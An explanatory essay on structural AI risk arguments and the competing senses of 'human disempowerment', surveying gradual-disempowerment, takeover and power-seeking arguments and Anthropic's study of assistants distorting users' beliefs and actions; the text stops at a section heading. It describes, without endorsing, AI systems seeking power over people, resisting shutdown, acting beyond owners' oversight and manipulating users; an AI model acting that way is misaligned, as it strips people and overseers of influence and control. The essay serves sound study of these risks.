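# What structural AI risk arguments mean by human disempowerment

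## The arguments and the ambiguity in "disempowerment"

Structural AI risk arguments hold that artificial intelligence could do humanity severe and lasting harm through incentives and competition among many ordinary actors, even if no single AI system seizes power and no single person sets out to misuse one. These actors are companies that want to cut costs, governments that do not want to fall behind their rivals, and consumers who like what AI does for them. Writers on the subject usually call the outcome human disempowerment. Researchers have discussed these arguments since at least 2019, and in October 2026 CBS News brought one of them to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Writers still do not agree on what "disempowerment" means, which causes some of the disagreement over the arguments.

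### What makes an argument structural

Two other kinds of story about AI catastrophe are better known. In a misuse story, someone uses an AI system to do harm on purpose, for instance to design a pathogen. In a takeover story, AI systems seize power. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word "takeover" for cases where they do so actively. Dung gives a short version of the takeover story in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung argues that disempowering humanity would help an AI system achieve many misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend), so a misaligned AI will try to do it, and that if it tries and is capable of it by 2100, humanity will be disempowered by then. This argument supports its conclusion only if an AI system makes the attempt.

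A structural argument needs no such attempt. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed the label when most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. They objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent and still disputed interpretation, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a general war that few of them wanted.

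In their other example, pressure on engineers contributed to a fatal accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive one would have made the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

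Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude from cases like these that a risk is structural to the extent that changing one agent's behaviour would barely affect it. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse or accidents looks instead for an agent who could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

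Structural risk has no sharp boundary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists it beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and describes the four areas as overlapping and incomplete. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the name "systemic risks" for much the same category and point out that these risks do not require any single AI system to behave badly. Structural arguments can still include very badly behaved AI systems, as two of the following three do.

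*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they cannot run without people. It argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking in one role after another, these systems will depend less on people, and people will have less influence over them, perhaps irreversibly.

*What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes two linked failures. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can easily measure, so society drifts away from what people intend. In the second, the search for systems that perform well finds some that tend to expand their own influence, and these "influence-seeking" patterns spread unless something holds them back.

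*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Darwinian reasoning to AI development. It argues that companies and militaries will keep and copy whichever AI agents do best under competition. Hendrycks expects these agents to be selfish, meaning that they propagate themselves at humans' expense, whether or not they intend to.

All three arguments meet the avalanche criterion because, in each, whoever holds back loses ground. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist the pressure to cut human involvement to be replaced by those who give in. Christiano imagines some states slowing down and then falling behind economically and militarily. In Hendrycks's version, some developers build altruistic AI systems, but less altruistic systems outcompete them.

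The early stages of disempowerment might feel like success to the people involved. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a financial firm deploys AI systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy. These early adopters succeed, so their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the AI systems had the better strategy.

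### A comfortable person whom nobody needs

Suppose a few decades from now a woman called Marta has an income from a public dividend and some shares, and it goes up every year. No firm would pay for her work, since AI systems do it better and for less, and the state doesn't need her as an official, a soldier or a taxpayer. She votes in every election and the votes are counted honestly, but the result changes nothing, because ministers of every party rely on AI systems they don't understand well enough to overrule. Is Marta disempowered?

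If "disempowerment" means losing economic relevance (the degree to which firms and states need people's labour, skills or cooperation), she is plainly disempowered. If it means losing influence (the degree to which people's choices make a difference), she is too, although this case needs some care because one vote almost never decides an election today either. However, millions of votes cast the same way no longer make the difference they used to.

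Control means being able to set an outcome as one chooses and correct it if it goes wrong. Marta never had that over her country's policies, so she can't have lost it, though the electorate as a body or the ministers may have. Her welfare, meaning how well her life goes, may be better than her parents' was, if income is a fair guide. However, Grey and Segerie describe a possible future in which people are safe and materially comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose, because AI is better than they are at everything that used to give life meaning. Marta could be one of them, or she could find happiness in a new pursuit such as the cello.

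Like Marta, a retired nurse today has an income and no employer who needs her, but few people would call her disempowered. Her vote still has some influence, because governments worry about how pensioners will vote. So the loss of economic relevance alone is probably not what makes Marta's situation seem troubling. If Marta's income were halved but elections decided policy again, she would be poorer but have more influence.

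Researchers' definitions also differ on whether Marta's case counts as disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way of getting it back. They add that this could happen even if people survive and prosper materially. Marta's society qualifies if its condition is permanent and other societies share it. In their core argument, Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered people as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Marta commands some resources, so she is at most partly disempowered in this sense. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish a milder, "relative" form of disempowerment in which people stay prosperous.

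*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the word in another sense. It studies "situational" disempowerment in conversations between people and AI assistants, in which, for example, an assistant leads someone into value judgements or actions that are not authentically their own. Privacy restrictions limited the analysis to single chat transcripts, and the paper notes that a person can be disempowered in this way without any loss of underlying capacity. 80,000 Hours concedes that some apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems run for them.

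Each of these uses is fine, but it is a mistake to establish disempowerment in one sense and then draw a conclusion that requires it in another.

### Cause, loss and harm

A given meaning of "disempowerment" can play any of three roles in an argument. It can be the cause that drives the process, the loss (what people no longer have at the end), or the harm that makes the loss bad.

In a simple structural argument, AI systems take over Marta's work, so nobody needs people like her. The government therefore starts to ignore them, which eventually leads it to cut the dividend, and she goes hungry. Here, losing economic relevance causes a loss of influence, which harms her welfare. Someone else might end the story before the dividend is cut, on the grounds that living at the mercy of institutions one cannot affect is bad enough. The loss of influence is then itself the harm, and the argument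 makes no claim about welfare.

Bales usefully separates whether AI systems that gained power would thereby disempower humans from whether that would be undesirable. His paper mostly addresses the first question. Disempowerment can occur without being undesirable. As he notes, a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society is a different matter from the loss of democratic control.

To find out which senses of "disempowerment" an argument depends on, we can suppose that people keep one of the things they are said to lose, leave the rest of the argument unchanged, and check whether the conclusion still follows. We can then repeat this for each sense. If firms and the state still need Marta's work, the simple argument gives no reason for the government to stop listening to her, so that argument depends on her losing economic relevance. If instead the dividend is safe forever, it no longer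 follows that Marta will go hungry, but it still follows that she has lost her say in how the country is run.

So the result depends on which conclusion is meant, and authors often draw more than one. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that there would be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and also that this loss could plausibly lead to human extinction. The second conclusion may require a sense of "disempowerment" that the first does not.

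The test has a weakness, because these things may be so entangled that one could not remain while the others fell. Perhaps no state would keep paying people forever once it had stopped listening to them. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how states behave, and it needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say of AI risk scenarios in general that each step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe requires a separate argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

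"Humanity" losing influence can also mean that every human being loses it or only that most do. If a few hundred owners of AI companies keep control of the economy, nearly everyone has lost influence, but humans still decide what happens. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity as a species losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On his account, the species keeps that influence even if a single human dictator holds all of it. It is likely to be easier to argue that most people will lose influence than that everyone will, since the first argument needs only some humans to gain at the expense of others. Evidence that most people are losing influence, such as a rising share of income going to the owners of AI companies, is not yet evidence that everyone will.

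These distinctions affect which objections succeed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control of their situation, given how selfish and incompetent humans often are. If "effective control" includes the power to take the decisions back, this also answers the worry about influence, because someone who can reverse a decision can still affect it. If it means only that events turn out the way people would like, the point is about welfare, since Marta may have an excellent government and still have no say in it.

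In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the process itself, arguing that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would limit them, such as political mobilisation and open social conflict. This objection depends little on what "disempowerment" means, because people who successfully resist the process may keep both their influence and their incomes.

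The force of the objection from rising living standards depends a great deal on which meaning of "disempowerment" is intended. Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument early on, asking whether technological disruption hasn't usually improved human welfare overall. The objection is fair against the version of Marta's story in which she goes hungry, but it has much less force against the version that ends while she is still comfortable, because her income rises throughout that version. Christiano also expects people to get richer "for a while" as they gradually lose control.

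## Control, influence, economic relevance and welfare

Anyone who can set an outcome as they choose, and correct it if it goes wrong, has both control and influence over it. Many people have influence without control, because their choices affect the outcome but don't settle it. Neither term means much until we say who has the control or influence, and over what. For example, a driver controls where her car goes but has practically no influence on the price of petrol.

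Economic relevance depends on what firms and states need from people, so people can lose it without changing themselves, as typesetters did when newspapers switched to computers. Besides labour and skills, firms and states need people's cooperation, which includes paying taxes, serving in an army and obeying the law when no police officer is watching. Customers' spending counts here as influence rather than cooperation, because it affects what firms produce.

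Income measures part of people's welfare, and economists have good data on income, but a rich person can be lonely, ill or bored.

### Four cases that pull the senses apart

A single voter in a large election has influence without control. One measure of that influence is the chance that the vote decides the result. In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member's vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time if each of them is equally likely to vote either way. Even that member doesn't control the result. If a million other voters each decide by tossing a fair coin, the chance that they split evenly is about 1 in 1,250, and it is far smaller when one side has a clear lead. A voter's influence therefore shrinks as the electorate grows but never quite reaches zero.

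The electorate as a body may have control, because it can choose a government and later remove it. In *Democratic control*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2013) holds that people control a state only if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. *On the People's Terms*, the book that contains this chapter, contrasts such influence with the merely "wayward" kind. Drivers stuck in a traffic jam are a good example of wayward influence, because their choices of route together produce a jam that none of them wants.

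A comfortable retiree has high welfare and little economic relevance. She controls much of her own life because she decides how to spend her days, and her vote counts as much as a worker's.

An enslaved worker has economic relevance but almost no control and usually very low welfare. Cotton planters in the American South needed enslaved people's labour and paid high prices for it, but this did not give the workers a decent life or a say in it. They had a little influence because they could work slowly, break tools or run away, but slaveholders used violence to limit it. Being needed gives people something to withhold, but this helps them only if they can withhold it without suffering too much harm.

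Well-fed farm cattle have their material needs met but have almost no influence. A cow that bellows may get her feed sooner, but the farmer decides where she lives, whether she breeds and when she dies. Economic relevance is hard to apply to her, because the farmer needs her milk or meat but not her skills or willing cooperation. Her welfare may be quite good for as long as that suits the farmer.

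| Case | Control | Influence | Economic relevance | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single voter (over who governs) | None | Slight | Could be high or low | Could be high or low |
| A comfortable retiree | Over daily life, not over government | Slight, through voting and spending | Little or none | High |
| An enslaved worker | Almost none | Little | High | Low |
| Well-fed farm cattle | None | Almost none | Needed as stock, not as workers | Needs met while it suits the farmer |

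The cattle also show why a good outcome is poor evidence of power. In *Power and luck*, Lukes and Haglund ask whether we sometimes credit people with power when they are only lucky. They consider the suggestion that luck lets some people get what they want without trying. Cattle with a kind farmer are lucky in this sense. The retiree is partly lucky too, and the size of the pension doesn't show whether the retiree also has some power. That depends on whether pensioners could vote out a government that cut their pensions.

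Control includes influence by definition. Any other link between the four senses can fail, though this doesn't show that it usually does. Someone who expects people to become poor once nobody needs their work can accept every row of the table, but then has to explain why most people would not end up like the retiree.

### Power over people and power to do things

Political theorists commonly distinguish *power-over* from *power-to*. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a standard account of power-over, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Max Weber had earlier defined power as the chance of realising one's own will even against the resistance of others (quoted in *Studying Power*, on the website Who Rules America?).

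Power-to is the capacity to do things, whether or not anyone else is involved. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin noted that "power" shares its root with the French *pouvoir*, "to be able". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* also says that Peter Morriss and Steven Lukes treat power as dispositional. Someone can have power they never use, just as a glass can be brittle without ever breaking.

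Morriss also distinguishes ability from "ableness", a distinction the political scientist Keith Dowding considers important for measuring what people are capable of. Roughly, an ability is something a person can do given the right conditions, while ableness also requires that the conditions hold. An accountant whose firm replaces her with an AI system still has the ability to do accounts. If no other firm will hire an accountant, she has lost the ableness to earn a living from accounting.

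Morriss warns against the "vehicle fallacy", the mistake of reducing power to the resources behind it. Dowding thinks this is not a mistake if we measure the resources correctly. The dispute has practical relevance for Marta because her bank balance is good evidence of what she can buy, but much weaker evidence of whether she could stop the government from changing the rules under which she receives the money.

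Someone can also have power-over without using it, a point for which Bales cites Pettit. Suppose an enslaved worker has an indulgent master who never gives her an order she minds and lets her run the household as she likes. He could change this tomorrow, so he still has power over her in Dahl's sense. For Pettit she is also unfree, because nothing she controls stops him from interfering. Her daily life might look much like a free servant's, and an observer who recorded only what the master did would miss his power over her. Whether unused power is bad for someone who lives well is a separate question.

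### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In a paper that first circulated in April 2024, Bales uses these ideas to distinguish three forms of human disempowerment.

*Domination* means that someone else has illegitimate power over you. Bales shows why legitimacy matters with an example from the philosopher Amy Allen. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, because they do things they would not otherwise do. But they have consented to this power, and the coach uses it to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

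Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, which leaves some cases open. One is an AI system that pays people good wages to work for its own purposes. Allen discusses a view on which power over someone is domination unless its holder exercises it for that person's benefit, so this employer dominates its staff. On another view, the employer does not dominate its staff as long as they in fact benefit. Bales prefers the stricter view and would weigh the harm of domination against the wages.

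*Incapacitation* is the loss of one kind of power-to, the capacity to build a flourishing life. AI systems would cause it if they undermined people's ability to get food and shelter, form relationships or find meaning in what they do. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

These three forms correspond only partly to control, influence, economic relevance and welfare. Disenfranchisement is closest to a loss of influence, but only of influence over the broad course of civilisation. Bales imagines people who keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society here while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. These people might have as much control over their towns and governments as anyone has ever had, yet Bales counts them as largely disenfranchised. He grants that some would refuse to call this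 disempowerment, and thinks the choice of word depends partly on how bad the situation is.

Incapacitation lies between a loss of control over one's own life and a loss of welfare. In its severe forms, it is also the closest of the three to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. Someone can lose the capacity to build a good life and still be given one. If machines kept people healthy and cheerful in lives they had no part in shaping, those people would be incapacitated, but their welfare would be high on the view that welfare consists in feeling well. Someone with every opportunity to build a good life can also choose badly and end up with low welfare.

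Domination fits worst. It resembles a loss of control, since a person whom someone else can overrule at any time controls her life only by permission. But domination requires a dominator, and people can lose control without one. If an economy becomes so complicated that no minister, company or AI system can steer it, voters have lost control, but nobody has gained power over them. Structural arguments often describe something like this, so they may be right even if nobody is dominating us. Influence, economic relevance and welfare can also all stay high under domination, as they may for the worker with the indulgent master.

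No form in Bales's list corresponds to a loss of economic relevance, although human labour plays a large part in his reasoning. One reason he gives for AI systems to seek power over people is to direct their work. In that part of his account, being useful endangers people, whereas in the gradual-disempowerment argument it protects them. Both could be true, since workers' usefulness can lead an enslaver to exploit them and an employer to bargain with them. Bales himself notes that AI systems would have one less incentive to avoid harming humans if humans had nothing to offer them.

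### How much power AI systems would need

Bales distinguishes power-to, which everyone can gain at once, from domination, which requires someone to be dominated. When a researcher finds a cure for cancer, for example, the researcher gains wealth and the patients gain healthy years in which to do things. The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, and these are forms of power-to. Bales shows that it is therefore a confusion of the two kinds of power to argue that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain is always another's loss.

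So the argument needs an extra step, and Bales considers two versions of it. AI systems might use their power-to to gain power over people, either to make them work or to stop them from switching the systems off. This requires the systems' abilities to fall within what he calls a Goldilocks zone. Systems much weaker than people can't take power, while much stronger ones have little use for human workers and little to fear from human anger. The argument also works best if force serves the systems better than trade, which isn't obvious. People would resist force, perhaps with the help of their own AI systems, and paying people may be cheaper.

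Alternatively, AI systems might take resources that people need, such as land, energy and factories. This could happen even if humans are neither useful nor threatening to them, so it doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it does require systems with very ambitious goals. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system whose goal is to make money without limit, over any period and by any means, with one whose goal is to advise on a single trade within the next minute. Only the first might have a reason to strip the world of resources.

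Bales therefore concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require very strong AI empowerment. Some systems would need far-reaching goals that people failed to shape, abilities well beyond human ones, and the means to take nearly everything. He doesn't think all his assumptions must hold, but he finds the existing arguments for them speculative and considers the matter unsettled. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

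This conclusion doesn't directly apply to structural arguments, because Bales is writing about takeover. He acknowledges in his footnotes that many systems with narrow goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people, even though none of them aims to. He compares them to locusts, which can strip an area of its vegetation although each one eats very little. He sets this possibility aside because he thinks interactions among many systems would require a separate paper. Structural arguments are about these interactions. They don't need an insatiable AI system, but they have to explain why the small effects add up and why people don't notice and stop them.

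### Control as setting and getting goals

Bales says little about what control is, and neither does most of the literature on losing control of AI, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states.

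Each condition in the definition excludes a different kind of case. Trying to travel faster than light isn't control, because the goal is unattainable. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating didn't control the outcome, because nobody can win reliably. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever we do.

Chin and colleagues name four requirements for control. Suppose a company wants to keep its office within two degrees of 20°C. First, it must be able to set that goal and change it later. Second, it needs a working control loop that repeatedly senses the temperature, decides what to do and does it. Third, it needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the system. For example, the heater must be powerful enough for January. Fourth, the parts of the system must work towards compatible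 goals. If the heating and the air conditioning counteract each other, the office may never settle at 20°C.

They apply the same analysis to individuals, to coordinated groups such as firms and states, and to humanity as a whole. Their example of humanity in control is the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the bans allowed it to recover gradually. Their example of a firm losing control is Klarna, a payments company that replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI system. The system resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with a reported average of eleven for human staff, but service got much worse in unusual cases and Klarna went back to hiring people.

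The Klarna case shows how Chin and colleagues' concept differs from control as the ability to set an outcome and correct it. Klarna noticed the problem and fixed it, so it arguably had control in that sense throughout. Chin and colleagues would say that it lost control at a lower level, serving customers well, but kept it at a higher one. They regard lower-level losses as ordinary, as when a person misses a train or a government loses an election. They care most about whether the person or group can recover.

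Two of their points are particularly useful for structural arguments. The first is that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If people flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system is running the courts. The second is that a claim about lost control has to specify who has lost it and at what level. Marta has control over part of her life if she can decide to learn the cello and then learn it, even if her country's voters can no longer get the policies they set out to get.

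Their idea of control also differs from welfare because it requires that a goal not be a foregone conclusion. If AI systems supplied everything people wanted no matter what they did, nobody would control the supply, even if life was pleasant.

The definition is harder to apply to humanity than to an office. Chin and colleagues accept that humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives, so its goals have to emerge from what billions of people do. They would infer a large group's goals from its behaviour, which they admit may be rather subjective. But if AI systems gradually changed what a society does, an observer could conclude either that the society had lost control or that it had adopted new goals and was achieving them. To tell these apart, we would need evidence of what people want that is independent of that behaviour, such as whether they would endorse the change once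 they understood it.

### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, centres on whether people's goals and values are really their own. The researchers call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic to her values, or her actions do not match those values.

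They illustrate this with someone who is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above the environment when that is not what she really thinks. Or she might know the facts and what she thinks, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write a public comment, which then misstates her position.

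The definition excludes several things that other writers would call disempowerment. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values, so someone who switches from celestial navigation to GPS is not disempowered in this sense. Deferring to others doesn't count in itself. Living in a world that doesn't match one's values doesn't count either, provided one sees it clearly and responds to it in one's own way.

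The researchers analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. It kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of a problem. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

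A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards, so the ratings mostly measure disempowerment *potential*, which is whether the conversation could plausibly lead to distortion. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

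The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. Users had apparently acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

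Users asked what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Mostly, they weren't tricked into this. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers couldn't tell whether people's use of AI had changed or only the kind of user who leaves a rating.

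These rates are valuable evidence about how people use one company's assistant, but they don't measure people's influence over society. Influence depends on whether institutions respond to what people choose, and a chat transcript reveals almost nothing about that. The study also gives every conversation equal weight, so a minister who lets an assistant decide a policy counts the same as a teenager who lets it write a break-up message, even though the minister's conversation affects the country far more.

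Situational disempowerment and lack of influence can each occur without the other. A head of government with wildly false beliefs is situationally disempowered but has great influence. Marta might talk to an assistant every day, believe only true things, act on her own values and be rated "none" in every category, even though her vote has no effect. So the low rates of severe disempowerment potential are not evidence against gradual disempowerment, and the apparent rise in disempowerment potential is not evidence that gradual disempowerment has begun.

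The researchers think people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous AI systems. If the assistants distort their teammates' values and the teams still outcompete people who work alone, economically and culturally important work may drift away from what humans care about, even if a human is nominally in charge. Bales raises a similar possibility, that AI systems could shape civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and want. People's choices would still make a difference, so they would have influence by the usual test, but it would be doubtful whether the influence was theirs. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to compare the work of such teams with that of people working alone and then follow its effects on firms, governments and culture, neither of which the study of Claude conversations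 did.

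## The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues look for disempowerment in the economy, the state and culture, which they call societal systems. They ask why these systems mostly work in people's favour today, and whether that would last if AI did most of the work. Their argument consists of six claims, which in plainer words are:

1. People take part in large societal systems such as governments and markets. These systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
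2. People keep the systems aligned in two ways. They do it explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on human labour and thought, people will be less able to align them in either way, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively and make the outcomes worse.
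5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the others.
6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially all together, people will probably end up disempowered. In the extreme, they may be unable to feed or protect themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

In this literature, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count.

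The opening claim is weaker than it may sound. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues say only that AI threatens whatever alignment today's systems have with people, and deny that these systems are just or give people everything they want. Kulveit's short version of the argument, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), is also conditional. He writes that to the extent that civilisation is aligned with humans, this is mostly because humans are extremely useful to it. Someone who thinks governments mostly serve the rich can accept this, though she will also think most people have less to lose.

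It is less clear what the systems are supposed to be aligned with. The six claims are about people's preferences and what they want. The paper's abstract uses "human interests", but the abstract of the shorter conference version, *Position* (2025), has "human preferences" in the corresponding sentence. One co-author, replying to a reader's comment, returned to interests, saying that long-lasting technological unemployment would tend to make civilisation serve humans' interests more and more poorly. Preferences and interests often coincide. But suppose Marta prefers an AI companion that flatters her, though she would be better off with one that sometimes disagreed. An economy that gets better at selling flattery then becomes more aligned with her preferences and less with her interests.

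### Why institutions serve people

Explicit alignment consists of deliberate actions, such as voting a government out or buying bread from a different shop. The paper's abstract calls voting and consumer choice "control mechanisms", which overstates their power, since a single voter or shopper has only influence. The rest of the argument requires only influence, so the overstatement does little to weaken it.

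Implicit alignment doesn't require anyone to intend it. A bakery has to pay its bakers enough that they turn up, and it can't easily use mouldy flour if the bakers would tell the neighbours. A government that wants tax revenue and soldiers has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, even if no minister cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this kind of alignment because they have never seen what happens without it. That is plausible, but hard to test for the same reason. States that rely on oil revenue may be the closest real example of its absence.

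David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that liberal democracy spread because it helped states compete, since schooling people and giving them a say made a country richer and stronger in war. He thinks moral enlightenment had little to do with it.

Slavery is a difficulty for this account, since slaveholders needed enslaved workers and still treated them very badly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, noting that plenty of dictators have ruled badly while relying heavily on their people. Being needed is therefore not enough to secure decent treatment. But the argument requires only that people who are no longer needed will tend to be treated worse than they otherwise would be. Slavery is consistent with that, because a slaveholder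 with no use for workers has even less reason to feed them.

Mowshowitz also thinks the paper says too little about rebellion. Even a dictator has to worry that people will revolt if he goes too far, and this threat will fade as AI gets better at policing and fighting. The threat also depends partly on people being needed, because a dictator has so far needed soldiers willing to crush a revolt.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that explicit alignment weakens along with implicit alignment. This isn't obvious, because millions of people whose work nobody needed could still vote for a government that looked after them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the explicit methods depend on the implicit ones. People can spend because somebody pays them, and a government respects an election result partly because it couldn't run the country against the will of people whose votes it had ignored.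 If elections could hold up without this support, people would keep their influence after losing their economic relevance, and disempowerment would not follow.

### The economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy mainly as workers and customers, and most customers get their money from work. When an AI system can do a job better and more cheaply than a person, an employer who keeps a person in the job falls behind competitors who switch. As wages fall, people's spending makes up a smaller share of demand, and firms have less reason to produce what people want.

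People could still get richer while this happened. Duvenaud imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people's spending grew tenfold, people could on average buy ten times as much as before, but their share of all spending would fall to a hundredth of what it was. Firms would then decide what to build based mostly on demand from other customers, such as AI-run companies.

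If people own those companies, the profits may flow back to them. Mowshowitz thinks the paper needs a seventh claim here, that AI systems will increasingly act without any owner directly controlling them. An owner who insists on approving each decision is slow, and loses to one who tells an AI system to make as much money as possible and then leaves it alone.

Mowshowitz's extra claim, the seventh, is about control, while the others in this part of the argument are about economic relevance. Owners who live on dividends never depended on anyone needing their labour, so the argument from lost wages doesn't apply to them. That argument can at most show that the majority of people will lose influence. To show that everyone will, Kulveit and colleagues need something like Mowshowitz's claim.

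In reply to comments, one of the paper's authors gave another argument for the same conclusion. The author argued that AI systems will mostly answer to companies and governments rather than to individuals, and that these organisations are less aligned with people than they seem. Even chief executives and prime ministers, the author wrote, often serve their institutions more than they direct them. That may be true of many leaders, but they usually still have some influence, and the author would need a further argument to show that AI would remove it.

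Culture also depends on people. Beliefs and customs have always had to spread from one human mind to another, so customs that ruined or killed their followers tended to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this has kept cultural evolution roughly compatible with human life. If AI systems write most of what people read, keep people company and pass ideas to other AI systems, harmful ideas could spread without healthy people to carry them.

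People's influence over culture depends on whether ideas need human minds, and that might change even if every firm still needed workers. Losing this influence is therefore not, strictly speaking, a loss of economic relevance, though Kulveit's short version covers both with the word "useful". A policy that kept everyone in paid work might protect people's position in the economy and the state while doing little to protect their influence over culture.

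*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still be the audience for culture even if AI supplied most of it, and they would decide what sells as long as they have most of the money. It adds that people exploited by AI products would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This answer is reasonable for harms that show up quickly but weaker for harms that take a generation to appear. It also depends on people keeping their money, which the economic argument disputes.

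The state relies on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, and AI could replace them in all three roles. Governments could tax AI companies' profits, use AI systems to fight and police, and let them administer the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to keep making decisions in name while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

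Duvenaud thinks voters might like this at first, because politicians with good AI advisers would represent them better. He expects trouble once perhaps 30% or 40% of people have no job and plenty of time to protest. Governments can tolerate civil disobedience today partly because most people have to go to work, and governments have to let people move around freely so that they can work. If most people no longer worked, Duvenaud thinks a state that let everyone protest as effectively as they can now would collapse, so governments would restrict protest.

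Wiblin pointed out the tension that people would lose their political freedom because they had become so good at using it, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. On his account, losing economic relevance may at first give people more influence over the government, but they later lose that influence because the government has more to fear from them and less to gain from leaving them alone.

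Duvenaud also worries about what people would do to one another. Today, if my neighbour starts a successful business, it usually doesn't make me poorer. But if we both live on a fixed public fund, any increase in her share reduces mine, so I have a reason to want her to be less persuasive than I am. He admits that people might instead campaign together for a larger fund.

### How trouble spreads

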